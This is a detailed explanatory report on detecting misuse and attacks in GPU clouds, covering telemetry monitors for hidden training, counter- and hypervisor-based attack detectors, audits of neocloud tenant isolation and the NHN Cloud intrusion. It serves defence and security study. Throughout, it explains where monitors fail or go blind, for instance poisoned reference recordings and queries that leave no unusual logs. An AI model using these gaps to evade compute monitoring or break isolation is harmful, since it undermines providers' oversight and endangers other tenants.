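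With very long groups, a tenant could hide a little training in a day of inference. Kimpson's single-GPU monitor used much shorter groups, examining overlapping five-second windows and raising an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes that Kimpson scored, which lasted between five seconds and four minutes.

Even that monitor might raise too many false alarms for a large cloud. It raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, and the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time. At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the calculation shows why a result that looks excellent on one GPU needs a much longer test.

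### When training counts as misuse

Training is one of the main things customers pay for on most AI clouds, so even a perfect training detector would mostly flag permitted work. The provider therefore needs something to compare the detector's result with.

A contract can supply this. If a customer has agreed to run only inference, evidence of training is a good reason to ask questions. An account's history can also help. A company that has served one model for a year and suddenly starts training on every available GPU may have begun a new project, or somebody may have stolen its password. A login from an unfamiliar country on the same day would make theft more likely.

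Rules about the size of a training run are harder to apply. Between October 2023 and January 2025, for example, a US executive order required developers to report training runs that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A classifier that recognises training may not show how many operations the run used, and the A100 measurements suggest that power readings alone would not show this either.

A customer could also declare in advance what it will run, as Kimpson's monitor requires. The monitor learns only from recordings of the declared work and raises an alarm when the current looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing hidden training, but it was also in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. An alarm therefore means that the customer is doing something it did not declare, which could be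 an honest mistake or a change of plan.

The recordings of declared work have to be complete and contain nothing else. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the monitor raised alarms almost whenever the GPU was idle, which an operator would soon notice. Contaminated recordings were more dangerous. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 recorded windows used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss the hardest hidden run completely, without raising any extra alarms. A provider would therefore have to supervise the recordings. It would also have to repeat them on several days, because recordings of a few minutes from a single day led to alarms on 29% of the same work on other days.

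This might be practical for a customer who runs one model the same way for months. But a research group that tries new programs every day would keep setting off the alarm, and the provider would learn little from it.

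## Laboratory tests of detecting attacks from counters and hypervisor events

A classifier for detecting training or mining has to infer a customer's purpose from ordinary hardware use. Attacks should be easier to detect in one respect, because they often change how the attacked program or machine behaves. Several laboratory experiments have tested whether a monitor can detect this change during the attack. All the accelerator experiments used NVIDIA GPUs.

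### Comparing a GPU program with a trusted recording

In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) built a detector for GPU programs that should behave the same way every time, such as a finished neural network that runs the same layers for every input. They first run the program under safe conditions while CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface, repeatedly reads four performance counters. To detect tampering, they count instructions executed, data loaded, data stored and one rare kind of memory operation. On a V100 GPU, which has 80 compute units, each reading consists of 320 numbers, four per unit. The changes in these numbers over time form the reference trace.

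Comparing an entire GPU run with its reference works badly because one small delay misaligns everything after it. ShadowScope therefore divides the run into segments and checks each one separately. A neural network such as AlexNet, an image classifier, runs as a series of small GPU programs, roughly one per layer, and ShadowScope treats each program as a segment.

To find where a segment starts and ends, the researchers add a tiny marker function before and after each GPU program. It performs a burst of compare-and-swap operations, which change a value in memory only if nothing else has changed it first. Ordinary GPU programs rarely use this operation, so a spike in its counter shows the boundary. The marker can also signal the size of the input, which the checker uses to choose a reference.

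The checker then slides each new segment along its reference to find the best alignment and calculates how closely the two correlate. It accepts the segment if the correlation is above 0.8. After four rejections in a row, it reports an attack and stops the program. An attack that disturbed only three segments in a row would go undetected, but skipping a layer shifts all the layers after it, so the mismatches tend to continue.

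Almusaddar and colleagues tested four attacks. In the first, an attacker writes past the end of a buffer to make a GPU program run different code. The second uses a similar flaw to disable layers of a neural network, which makes its predictions little better than guesses. The third is Rowhammer, and the fourth abuses the memory's Rowhammer defence to force extra refreshes that slow down other programs. For each benchmark program, the researchers made 100 reference recordings, 100 more of normal runs and 100 of runs under attack.

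| Attack | GPU | Average detection rate | Average false positive rate | Worst false positive rate for one program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a program with a buffer overflow | Tesla V100 | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Disabling layers of a neural network | Tesla V100 | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Rowhammer | GeForce RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Slowing down memory | GeForce RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% | 12% |

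In the best cases the detector caught every attack, and for some programs it raised no false alarms. The worst results came from programs that finish quickly. CUPTI took fewer than 20 readings of some of them, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

ShadowScope stops the program when it raises an alarm, so a false alarm interrupts legitimate work. If a service answered a million harmless requests a day and ShadowScope checked each one as a separate run, a false positive rate of 2% would interrupt 20,000 of them.

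The tests also took place under controlled conditions, with only the benchmark running during the normal recordings. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran other programs alongside AlexNet and measured how similar its recordings remained to the originals. The similarity score, where 1 means identical, was 0.98 with AlexNet alone, 0.95 with extra copies of AlexNet and 0.90 with a simple program that adds lists of numbers. The researchers acknowledge that running other programs could cause more false alarms, but they did not measure how many.

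In the Rowhammer and slowdown tests, the detector recognised the memory accesses used in such attacks. The researchers did not report whether or when a bit flipped, so the tests don't show whether the detector would react before any damage.

### Obstacles to using ShadowScope in a cloud

A provider needs the customer's cooperation to use ShadowScope. CUPTI counts only the GPU programs in its own context (a process's workspace on the GPU), so the provider's profiler would have to run inside the customer's process. The customer would also have to add the markers to its code, and somebody would have to make trusted recordings of every program and input size. ShadowScope could suit a company that runs one model for months and wants to protect it, but it would not help a provider watch a hostile tenant, who would have no reason to cooperate.

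Giving customers access to the counters could also help them spy on each other. Almusaddar and colleagues explain that earlier researchers read GPU counters during a neural network's training to learn its layers and parameters. Zhang and colleagues list other attacks of this kind, including one on mobile GPUs that captured users' login details.

Almusaddar and colleagues therefore propose a hardware version called ShadowScope+. Each compute unit would collect its own counts and send them to a checking circuit on the same chip, so the main processor and driver would not need to read them. In a simulator set up to resemble the GTX 480, a 2010 gaming card with 15 compute units, the design slowed programs by 4.6% on average, with a range of 0.4% to 9.2%. The researchers simulated only the first two attacks and gave no false positive rate. The result gives chip makers a reason to study the idea,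 but cloud providers cannot buy hardware that uses it.

### Power readings during an attack

Coarse readings are much easier to collect. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) propose a monitoring chip for small AI devices, but their experiment used ordinary NVML readings from an L40S, a data-center GPU. They recorded 20 measurements ten times a second during six activities, including training, Rowhammer and simulated mining. Most recordings lasted five minutes.

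The training and Rowhammer programs both kept utilization at about 100%, but training drew 349 watts and Rowhammer drew 237. The training program repeated one large matrix multiplication without a pause, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, while the Rowhammer program spent most of its time waiting for memory.

A reading of 237 watts may be a sign of heavy memory use, but it doesn't identify Rowhammer, because many harmless programs also wait for memory. A language model in its decode stage, for example, could plausibly produce the same combination of full utilization and moderate power. Benda and colleagues did not test one. Their inference test was a small network that paused for 40 milliseconds between batches and registered 0% utilization. The card's memory-error counters didn't help identify the attack either, since they recorded nothing during the hammering.

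The results for the simulated miner are harder to accept, because the program was probably not doing any work on the GPU. It may have stalled. It was supposed to run the same matrix multiplications as the training program, yet the GPU drew only 87 watts and showed 0% utilization for the entire recording. Benda and colleagues suggest that mining code can use the GPU without raising the utilization reading. But any running program counts towards that reading, so a working miner should register, as the real miners that Tanana tested did.

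Benda and colleagues also say that zero utilization with high clock speeds is unlike any legitimate work. Their own inference test had both.

The simulated theft of model weights has a similar problem. The program was supposed to copy one gigabyte from the GPU to the host repeatedly, but the average recorded traffic was 603 kilobytes a second. At that speed, a single copy would take almost half an hour. Either the copying failed or the measurement missed nearly all of it, so this recording can't show what theft looks like.

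The researchers gave each job the GPU to itself because earlier recordings in shared mode showed 99% utilization on a supposedly idle GPU, caused by other users' jobs. That was a sensible way to get clean data, but the rejected recordings are closer to what a provider would see on a GPU with several tenants. On a GPU with one tenant, the readings might be as clean as in the experiment, but a Rowhammer attacker would have no other tenant's data on the card to corrupt. The attacker could still try to reach the host.

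### Looking for any unusual change

A provider could also look for unusual changes without knowing what the customer runs. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry*, built a detector that uses only measurements available on the host. They designed it to find faults that slow down AI jobs and did not test it on attacks. Its method could apply to attacks too, because it needs neither the customer's code nor examples of their normal work.

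The revised version from 2026 takes about 400 measurements from the processor, GPUs, memory, network and disks every tenth of a second. It summarises them in overlapping three-second windows and compares each window with all the earlier ones from the same run. Three statistical methods measure how unusual the window is. The first checks how far each measurement has moved from its average, and the second checks whether measurements that usually move together have stopped doing so. The third checks how easily repeated random splits of the data separate the window from the others. The detector flags a window when at least two methods classify it as unusual.

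It then looks for a match in a small library of known faults, such as a GPU running under a reduced power limit. Chen and colleagues deliberately created four kinds of fault. About 40% of the windows the detector flagged matched the fault they had created, and it flagged 51% of all the windows that matched. For the faults with a reported detection time, the average ranged from 35 to 164 seconds. Monitoring added about 1% to a job's running time.

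On healthy runs, none of the flagged windows matched a known fault. This does not mean the false positive rate was zero, because the detector can flag a healthy window that matches nothing in the library. A new attack would also match nothing, and the system leaves all flagged windows without a match for an engineer to read. There could be many of these, because one of the three methods assumes that about 1% of windows are abnormal, which would be 864 a day on a single server before the vote removes some.

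The detector also learns what is normal from the run itself, so it may miss a fault that is present from the start and never changes, as Chen and colleagues point out. A miner that started before the monitoring and ran steadily would presumably be just as hard to detect, while an attack that began halfway through a long training job would be easier to detect.

*eACGM* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) combines NVML readings with eBPF records from the Linux kernel and from AI software such as PyTorch. When Chen and colleagues ran it inside the guest, it found the four faults in their test, but it missed all four when they ran it from the host, where it could not follow the customer's software. A detector's published accuracy may therefore depend on access that a provider doesn't have.

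### Attackers in another MIG instance

Counters can also miss attacks on GPUs that a provider has divided with MIG, because the spy's activity and the victim's may not appear in the same set of counters. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite GPUGuard, a 2019 system that used performance counters before ShadowScope did, to detect and block attacks in which programs compete for the same part of a GPU. GPUGuard predates MIG, so its designers could assume that one set of counters would show both programs' activity.

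With MIG, each instance has its own counters. Nazaraliyev and colleagues conclude that neither GPUGuard nor ShadowScope is likely to detect an attacker in another instance. In their own attack, for example, the spy fills a pool of page counters that all instances share, but a monitor in the victim's instance would have no count of the spy's memory reads.

The separation is still worth having because it prevents one tenant from reading a neighbour's counters, but it also makes an attack hard for the targeted customer to detect. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest moving detection to the host, where the provider could compare activity across all the instances, but they did not build or test such a monitor.

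The suggestion seems reasonable, but adding up the readings from every instance might not be enough. The leak comes from shared parts of the system, so the monitor would need measurements of those parts, such as how often the driver migrates pages and for which tenant. Chen and colleagues' detector already runs on the host, but their experiments don't show whether it would detect a spy that causes tiny delays.

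### Detecting attacks inside a virtual machine

In most experiments with hypervisor records, researchers have tried to detect intruders inside a VM, who cannot alter those records. Such detection matters to an AI cloud when somebody breaks into an honest customer's VM and starts copying its data or hiding programs there.

Hirano and Kobayashi (2025), in *Hypervisor-based Double Extortion Ransomware Detection Method Using Kitsune Network Features*, tested a method for detecting data theft. They used BitVisor, a small hypervisor that records how the guest uses its disk, memory and network, observing memory accesses through the second-level page table. They had previously used disk and memory patterns to detect ransomware while it encrypted files, with an F score of 0.964. Because criminals often copy files out before encrypting them, the researchers wanted to detect this earlier step.

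Researchers ran two copying programs, rclone and MegaSync, and six ordinary applications, including Firefox, Word and Zoom. They repeated each test ten times and recorded 30 seconds of activity. They trained a neural network on 70% of the recordings and used it to classify the rest. With disk and memory patterns alone, its average F score for the two groups was 0.721. Adding network traffic raised the score to 0.887.

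Hirano and Kobayashi's tables of predictions, which add up five trials, also give the two kinds of error:

| Records used | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Copying runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Disk and memory | 22 of 84 (26%) | 32 of 111 (29%) |
| Disk, memory and network | 13 of 92 (14%) | 9 of 103 (9%) |

Network records help, but one false alarm in every seven harmless runs would be far too many for a cloud. Customers also use rclone and MegaSync for legitimate backups, so correctly detecting these tools wouldn't prove theft. The experiment ran one application at a time on a Windows desktop computer. Hirano and Kobayashi say that their method cannot separate programs that run together, because the hypervisor records the activity of the whole machine. An AI server that saves large checkpoints while it loads training data would be a much harder test.

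Introspection gives more specific evidence. *RealmEye* (2026) describes a test on Arm's confidential VMs, whose memory the ordinary hypervisor cannot read, so the checks run in a small trusted program that manages these VMs. The researchers loaded the Diamorphine rootkit into a VM and used it to hide a process. The VM's own commands no longer listed the process, but the outside check found it in the kernel's internal list. A second check examined the table that directs system calls to learn how the rootkit hid the process. On a clean system, the inside and outside lists matched exactly, and the researchers saw no false positives.

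This is good evidence that the method works, but it comes from one rootkit that left the process in the kernel's list. A more careful rootkit could remove the process from that list as well. But the process would still need time on the processor, which a hypervisor can detect. When an Intel or AMD processor switches between processes, the guest's kernel normally loads a new page-table address into a register, and the hypervisor can make that load trigger a VM exit.

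*Reliability and Security Monitoring of Virtual Machines using Hardware Architectural Invariants* presents HyperTap, a system that uses this kind of hardware behaviour to detect hidden rootkits, programs that gain privileges they should not have, and frozen operating systems. The paper reports reliable detection with low overhead in tests using real rootkits and exploits as well as deliberately introduced faults.

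*SBGen* uses another hardware record, Intel Processor Trace, which logs the path a program takes through its code. It passes traces of the guest's kernel to detectors that learn normal behaviour, and in experiments it detected real attacks on guest kernels quickly enough to be useful. Such a detector would have to learn the normal behaviour of each kind of guest, and AI customers often install their own kernels and drivers.

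### Detecting an escape

An escape from the VM is more serious than an intrusion inside it, but researchers have had much less to test on. *On Benchmarking Intrusion Detection Systems in Virtualized Environments* (2014) quotes the developers of one detector for hostile hypercalls, who said they could not build it to recognise known attacks because nobody had documented any. Instead, it learned normal behaviour and flagged departures from it. This approach can in principle catch a new attack, but it can also flag a harmless guest that does something unusual.

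Researchers have since created their own attacks. The University of Würzburg developed hInjector, a tool that adds hostile hypercalls to the normal activity of guests on the Xen hypervisor. A detector must find them among ordinary calls, which is more realistic than testing it on attacks alone. The result still depends on whether the injected calls resemble what a real attacker would send. NIST, the US standards agency, also ran two sample attacks based on published flaws in Xen and KVM. It wanted to develop a method for reconstructing attacks from the evidence they leave, so the exercise gives little evidence of how often a live monitor would catch one.

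Some systems rely partly on software inside the guest VMs. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes one that puts monitoring software on the hypervisor and in every VM, but says this doesn't scale well. A worse problem in an AI cloud is that a tenant trying to escape its VM could switch off the monitoring software there.

The survey also cites an analysis of 185 vulnerability reports, which found that 86.5% of attacks on rented cloud infrastructure start inside a VM. This supports watching the boundary between guest and hypervisor closely. But vulnerability reports describe possible attacks, so the share of real attacks that start inside a VM may be different.

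Container escapes are easier to observe because the host's kernel handles the container's system calls. *eBPF-PATROL* (Ghimire, 2025) uses eBPF to watch for forbidden system calls and attempts to gain extra privileges or escape the container. Ghimire reports high accuracy in realistic attack scenarios and an overhead below 2.5%. That overhead would be acceptable on most GPU servers.

A monitor of this kind might also catch the last step of an attack that begins on the GPU. In GPUBreach, for example, the hammering makes no system calls for eBPF to record, but a program that suddenly gains root privileges should stand out. The warning would come very late, because the attacker could then use root access to switch the monitor off.

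## Security audits of working AI clouds

In most laboratory attacks, the researchers set up the machines themselves. A real customer's safety also depends on how the provider has configured its networks, software and monitoring, and an outsider can check this only by testing a working cloud. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, ran such tests in 2026. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, describe the results. (Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs.)

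### How SemiAnalysis tested

Between April and July 2026, the firm tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. The providers supplied the clusters and knew that SemiAnalysis would rate them. The testers worked from their own rentals, as customers would, and also interviewed providers and their customers. They compared the installed software with the oldest versions that contain fixes for known flaws, and checked the settings of networks and dashboards. Every flaw they used was already public, and some had been public for more than three years.

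Nanos and colleagues told each provider what they had found and gave it 90 days to fix the problem before they published. When a provider was slow or hostile, they told its customers and investors. They say no deadline expired, though for some fixes they had only the provider's written confirmation.

The results are a poor guide to how common each fault is. Most of the providers are unnamed, and Nanos and colleagues don't count how many had each fault. The firm's follow-up rating, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), counts 323 providers in the market, so the 25 make up about 8% of it. The selection could also bias the results in either direction. A provider that expects an inspection can prepare for it, but one provider said it had handed over its cluster in a rush, before finishing the setup.

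SemiAnalysis sells data on these companies and offers consulting, which gives it a reason to publish striking findings. But its descriptions are specific enough for a provider to dispute. After it published a finding from 2025 about visible network endpoints, one provider's marketing team asked it twice to remove or reword the sentence. The team said engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025, which largely concedes the finding. SemiAnalysis corrected the date of the test but otherwise left the sentence unchanged.

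The audit tested isolation but not detection. In their accounts of the faults, Nanos and colleagues mention no provider whose monitoring detected them, so what each log would have shown has to be inferred from how the systems work.

### InfiniBand keys

The subnet manager, the program that issues InfiniBand's partition keys (P_Keys), also gives each device several other keys. These keys are numbers that a sender has to include for the network to accept a message. According to NVIDIA's security overview, they don't encrypt anything.

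Besides the partitions that separate tenants, every network has a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to reach all devices. A device can be a full or a limited member of a partition, and two limited members cannot communicate. If every tenant's server is a limited member of the default partition, the servers can all reach the subnet manager but not one another. NVIDIA's management software makes servers full members unless the operator changes the setting.

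One provider had created a separate partition for SemiAnalysis's cluster but left the default partition active. When the testers sent a standard query to the manager's directory, it returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which belonged to other customers. The testers stopped there. Such a list can reveal who else rents from the provider and which machines to attack, though it contains no customer data. This seems to be the finding that the marketing team objected to, which would date the test to November 2025.

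On another provider's cluster, the four rented servers belonged to their own partition and were also full members of the default one. They could not reach one another over InfiniBand, but the testers could list 80 machines on the network. The provider had also not set a management key (M_Key), which protects each device's settings.

Correct partitions might not have hidden those 80 machines. Tools that map an InfiniBand network usually send subnet management packets, and NVIDIA says that partition keys do not apply to these. A provider can block the tools by setting the M_Key to its strict level, which makes devices refuse even read requests that lack the right key. It can also configure each network card's firmware to stop the tenant's server from sending such packets.

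NVIDIA's management software has an event for each kind of wrong key, with these default settings:

| Event | What causes it | Severity | Raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad P_Key | A packet for a partition that the receiver doesn't belong to | Minor, or critical at a switch's external port | No |
| Bad M_Key | A management packet with the wrong key | Minor | No |
| SA_Key violation | A request to the manager's directory with the wrong key | Warning | Yes, at a threshold of five |
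| VS_Key violation | A diagnostic tool with the wrong key | Warning | No |

SemiAnalysis's queries would probably have triggered none of these events. In the first cluster, the default partition's key was valid. A directory request with no SA_Key counts as untrusted, but the manager still answers it unless the operator has turned on a stricter mode, which is off by default according to NVIDIA's manual. If the SA_Key still had a widely known value, as SemiAnalysis's advice to change it suggests, the query may have counted as trusted. The second cluster had no M_Key, so a tool could not have presented a wrong one.

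With the keys set correctly, the same queries would fail and leave log entries, but the log would undercount repeated attempts. When one machine repeats a forbidden request, the manager logs only some of the repeats, at increasingly long intervals, so a hundred attempts in a row would leave seven lines. An honest customer could also cause a few violations by running a standard diagnostic tool without the right key.

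Oracle describes a stricter arrangement in its own cloud. It makes tenants limited members of the default partition, gives every device a different management key, and changes those keys daily. Its security staff receive alerts about packets with the wrong P_Key and requests with the wrong SA_Key. This is Oracle's own account, but it shows that the protections can work at scale. Oracle also says it found little detailed public guidance on securing InfiniBand against hostile tenants, which may help explain other providers' mistakes.

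NVIDIA says that its isolation features "remain underutilized" because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. It now offers ready-made security profiles and a tool that checks the network's settings and logs for mistakes.

### A shared Kubernetes control plane

In a Kubernetes cluster, the control plane accepts commands and decides which machines, called nodes, run each container. Each node has an agent called the kubelet, which starts and manages its containers. Someone who can send commands to a kubelet may be able to run programs inside any container on that node.

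One provider used vCluster, software that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster, but here the tenants' containers still shared nodes and some control programs. From inside their rental, the testers could see the names of other tenants' workspaces and details of the physical machines. The software was more than two years out of date, and the network rules that should have kept tenants apart were not working properly. Every node's kubelet was reachable at a public internet address.

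The testers found three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in its space, and built one of them in an afternoon. The provider gave them a second account, and they ran code in it from their first. This is much stronger evidence than a list of hostnames, because one tenant controlled another's resources.

One real tenant on this cluster sold access to AI models, partly through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many model providers. An attacker on the cluster could have read those users' prompts or changed the answers. If a user's coding assistant ran commands automatically, a changed answer could have made it run the attacker's commands on the user's computer. Nanos and colleagues say they were able to read data from public AI services, but the only attack they describe on this cluster was between their own two accounts.

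The testers first looked around using permitted queries to the control plane, so its audit log, if the provider kept one, would show them as ordinary successful requests. A command sent straight to a kubelet would probably not appear in that log, because it bypasses the control plane. Network records would be more useful for detecting such a command, because a connection to a kubelet from a customer's container should look abnormal. The control plane and monitoring programs have good reason to contact a kubelet, but a customer's container has very little. An eBPF monitor on the node might also record a new program starting in the victim's container, though a customer fixing its own software could cause the same event.

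vCluster's maker replied in vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). It blames the provider for choosing an option called Shared Nodes, which it says is meant for teams inside one company. Its documentation tells clouds to use Private Nodes, which give each tenant separate machines. Even then, it says, the provider has to put each tenant's machines on a separate network.

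vCluster is defending its own product here, which it also advertises as helping providers meet SemiAnalysis's criteria. But Nanos and colleagues agree that the provider ignored the documentation. vCluster doesn't mention that Private Nodes, the option it recommends, became generally available only in August 2025. If the provider's copy of vCluster was as old as its other software, the provider installed it before then. The provider could still have upgraded, and eventually did after SemiAnalysis followed up several times over a few months.

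### A monitoring key that could read every tenant

Providers collect telemetry partly to detect when one tenant reaches another. At one of the tested clouds, the monitoring system gave a tenant access to everyone else's records.

This provider stored its measurements in Prometheus, a monitoring database, and showed them to customers through a Grafana dashboard. SemiAnalysis had rented four servers, but its dashboard also showed a machine that belonged to another customer. The testers reported this and then looked at how the dashboard fetched its data. It used an API key, a secret code that proves a program has permission, and the key gave access to every tenant's logs and measurements. Only the dashboard's display kept tenants apart, so anyone who used the key to query the database directly could see other tenants' data.

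In a basic check of what the key exposed, the testers found live GPU utilization, NVLink traffic, storage use in each directory, and the names of projects and containers. For tenants that served language models with vLLM, they could see how many requests arrived and how long the first token took. Some tenants were resellers, and their customers were visible too. The records covered banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

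With this key, a tenant could read the request counts of every monitored service without sharing a GPU with any of them or training a classifier. A side-channel attacker would need far more effort to learn as much. Container names may also include the name of the model, in which case the tenant would not have to guess it.

Records like these could show, for example, when a competitor starts a large job, how many GPUs it leaves idle and whether its service is gaining users. Someone with the key might also be able to tell training from inference, as Rahman and Tajdari did, but their classifier relied partly on power and memory readings, which Nanos and colleagues do not list.

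An attacker could also use the key to choose a target. The testers saw that some tenants were running Cockpit, a program for managing servers through a web browser, and thought these copies might have a known flaw. They did not test this because they had no such server of their own. They do not report finding prompts, model weights or training data, but the key gave access to logs as well as measurements, and logs sometimes contain sensitive text.

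GPU and hypervisor records would be useless for detecting this, because a query to a monitoring database puts no load on anyone's GPU and breaks no rule about memory. The evidence would most likely be in the database's query log, or in the access log of a web server in front of it, if the provider kept either. Each query would appear as a successful request with a valid key. If other customers' dashboards used the same key, queries about every tenant would arrive all day in normal use.

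The provider might still notice that the request came from a customer's machine instead of the dashboard server, or that one user was asking about many tenants in quick succession. To notice the second, the provider would have to match each query to the tenant who sent it, and if it can do that, it might as well refuse queries about other tenants.

The better design gives each tenant a separate key and has the database enforce the limits. A refused query would then be a useful security signal, because an ordinary dashboard doesn't need another tenant's data. The provider fixed the leak within a week, and SemiAnalysis checked the fix.

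### The computer inside the network card

A bare-metal tenant should be unable to change the network rules on its server's DPU, but SemiAnalysis found that this protection depends on a setting.

NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs have a private connection to the server, called RShim, which an administrator can use to log in to the card or install a new system on it. The default mode leaves this connection open to the server's administrator. That makes sense when a company owns both the card and the server, but the administrator of a rented bare-metal server is the tenant, whom the DPU is supposed to restrict. NVIDIA also offers a zero-trust mode that closes the connection, and publishes instructions for setting up bare-metal clouds this way, such as *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026).

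SemiAnalysis had checked only a handful of providers for this fault and found the connection open on at least one server. The testers report no attempt to use it, so the finding shows an exposed route but not a successful attack. A tenant who took over the card could affect later customers, because the DPU keeps its operating system in its own storage. A provider that reinstalled only the server's operating system would pass the altered card on to the next customer.

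A tenant can check for the connection without the provider seeing anything, because the only record would be on the tenant's own system. A login to the DPU should appear in the DPU's log and look abnormal, at least if the provider's staff always use the management network. But an intruder with full control of the card could delete that log, so the provider would need to copy it elsewhere in real time. Installing a new system would probably also cut the server's network connection for a while, which would look like a restart. Comparing the card's software with an approved copy when the server comes back would be more dependable, and reinstalling the software each time would be safer still.

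### An old container escape

SemiAnalysis also found servers that still had CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that NVIDIA had fixed in July 2025. The toolkit connects containers to a machine's GPUs. The Hacker News (2025) reported the flaw's severity score as 9.0 out of 10.

*NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains how the escape works. Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025. A customer supplies an image, the package of files and settings from which a container starts. Before the container starts, the toolkit runs a small setup program on the host with root privileges. In the affected versions, that program also picked up settings from the customer's image. A hostile image could use these settings to make the program load the attacker's code and run it as root. NVIDIA's fix stops the program from receiving these settings.

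SemiAnalysis tested for the flaw with an image whose code only recorded that it had run. At several providers, the code ran as root outside the container but still inside a VM, which the testers did not try to escape. An attacker would have needed a second flaw to get out of the VM, but any other customers with containers in the same VM would have been exposed. Nanos and colleagues also mention VM breakouts in their summary of results but don't describe one.

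The host's records should show this escape. The abnormal event is a trusted host program loading code from a customer's files, and an eBPF monitor could record which file the program opened. A scan of the image could also find the suspicious setting before the container starts. A rule that looks for programs suddenly gaining root privileges could miss the escape, because the setup program has them from the start. That program also runs every time a GPU container starts, so seeing it run does not indicate an attack. GPU readings would not help, since the escape happens before the customer's job begins.

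MITRE's official record of the flaw includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no known exploitation. CISA made that assessment on July 18, 2025, three days after NVIDIA announced the flaw, so it is weak evidence about exploitation in the following year.

SemiAnalysis's version checks are weaker evidence than the escape test. Old software may contain a known flaw, but a version number doesn't show whether a tenant could reach it. An unnamed provider failed all four checks. Microsoft's Azure passed all four in one comparison, but another Azure environment had an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. This difference suggests that a clean audit of one cluster doesn't mean the provider's other clusters are secure.

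### Other tests and customers' reports

Wiz says it had earlier used similar container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate, which runs AI models for its users, and at DigitalOcean, a general cloud company. Wiz sells security software, so it benefits from alarming results, but its findings match SemiAnalysis's on the main point, that a container should not be the only barrier between customers.

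Audits can also test whether providers keep their promises about data. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) briefly report that Dragos found several AI providers breaking their promise to keep no customer data. OpenRouter then removed 125 services it had listed as keeping none. The broken promises are a privacy failure, but they don't show that one tenant could reach another's data.

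Some customers have also complained about weak isolation. In *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*, Prior (2026) quotes Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, as saying that some leading neoclouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". According to Prior, Wendell found only one provider safe enough for customers' work. Wendell has presumably seen more of these companies than most outsiders, but he gave no technical details that anyone could check.

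Zhang and colleagues also tested a working cloud when they demonstrated their covert channel on Puzl's MIG instances. Providers could close the gaps that SemiAnalysis found by updating software or changing settings, but the covert channel used a buffer that all the instances on a GPU share, which Puzl could hardly have removed. The surest remedy would have been to stop putting different customers on the same GPU.

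## Reports of real intrusions and hijacked compute

SemiAnalysis's testers stopped once they had confirmed a flaw, but real intruders go further. Unlike an audit, a report on an intrusion can show what revealed the attackers, though few public reports include that detail.

### NHN Cloud

On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud published a notice about an intrusion at South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which it runs. NHN Cloud is the cloud arm of the South Korean internet company NHN. The center opened in October 2023 and runs AI work for about 200 institutions and companies, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026).

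An outsider gained unauthorized access to systems at NHN Cloud's Gwangju data center and installed malware, according to a notice quoted in *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026). The first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, and the attacker used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to get into a container. NHN Cloud also found traces of contact between outside systems and some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor. It had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

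Several outlets also report that the malware was on the hypervisors. If they are right, this would be the most serious of the three events a monitor might look for. It would also be a real attack that began at the GPU driver, which researchers had already shown was possible in the laboratory with GPUBreach.

KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* compares two accounts of the notice and finds that neither explains how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. KBY Technologies suggests that the driver itself could have been the route, but labels this as its own interpretation.

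As with GPUBreach, that interpretation holds only if the container used the host's driver. With passthrough, the attacker would still have needed a VM escape or some other way out.

NHN Cloud responded to the intrusion by disabling the API of a compromised management tool and revoking privileges that it believed had leaked, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). Tools that manage hypervisors can often install software on them, so an attacker who controlled this one might not have needed to break the hypervisor's isolation. This is only a guess, but the two routes would leave different evidence. An escape might leave a crashed device emulator or a strange hypercall, while commands from a stolen management account would look like maintenance.

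It is also unclear how the attack began. Attackers can usually exploit a GPU driver flaw only if they are already running code on the machine, but the notice describes the flaw as the way into the container. The attacker may have rented a container as an ordinary customer, stolen someone's account, or broken into a service that was open to the internet, and each of these would require a different defence.

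### Which flaw, and how long it took

NHN Cloud has not named the flaw or the driver version. NVIDIA had disclosed five serious flaws in its Windows and Linux GPU drivers on 30 September 2026, and some coverage mentions them alongside the intrusion. Nobody has established a connection, according to both ThreatRoundup and Antipov's *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* (2026).

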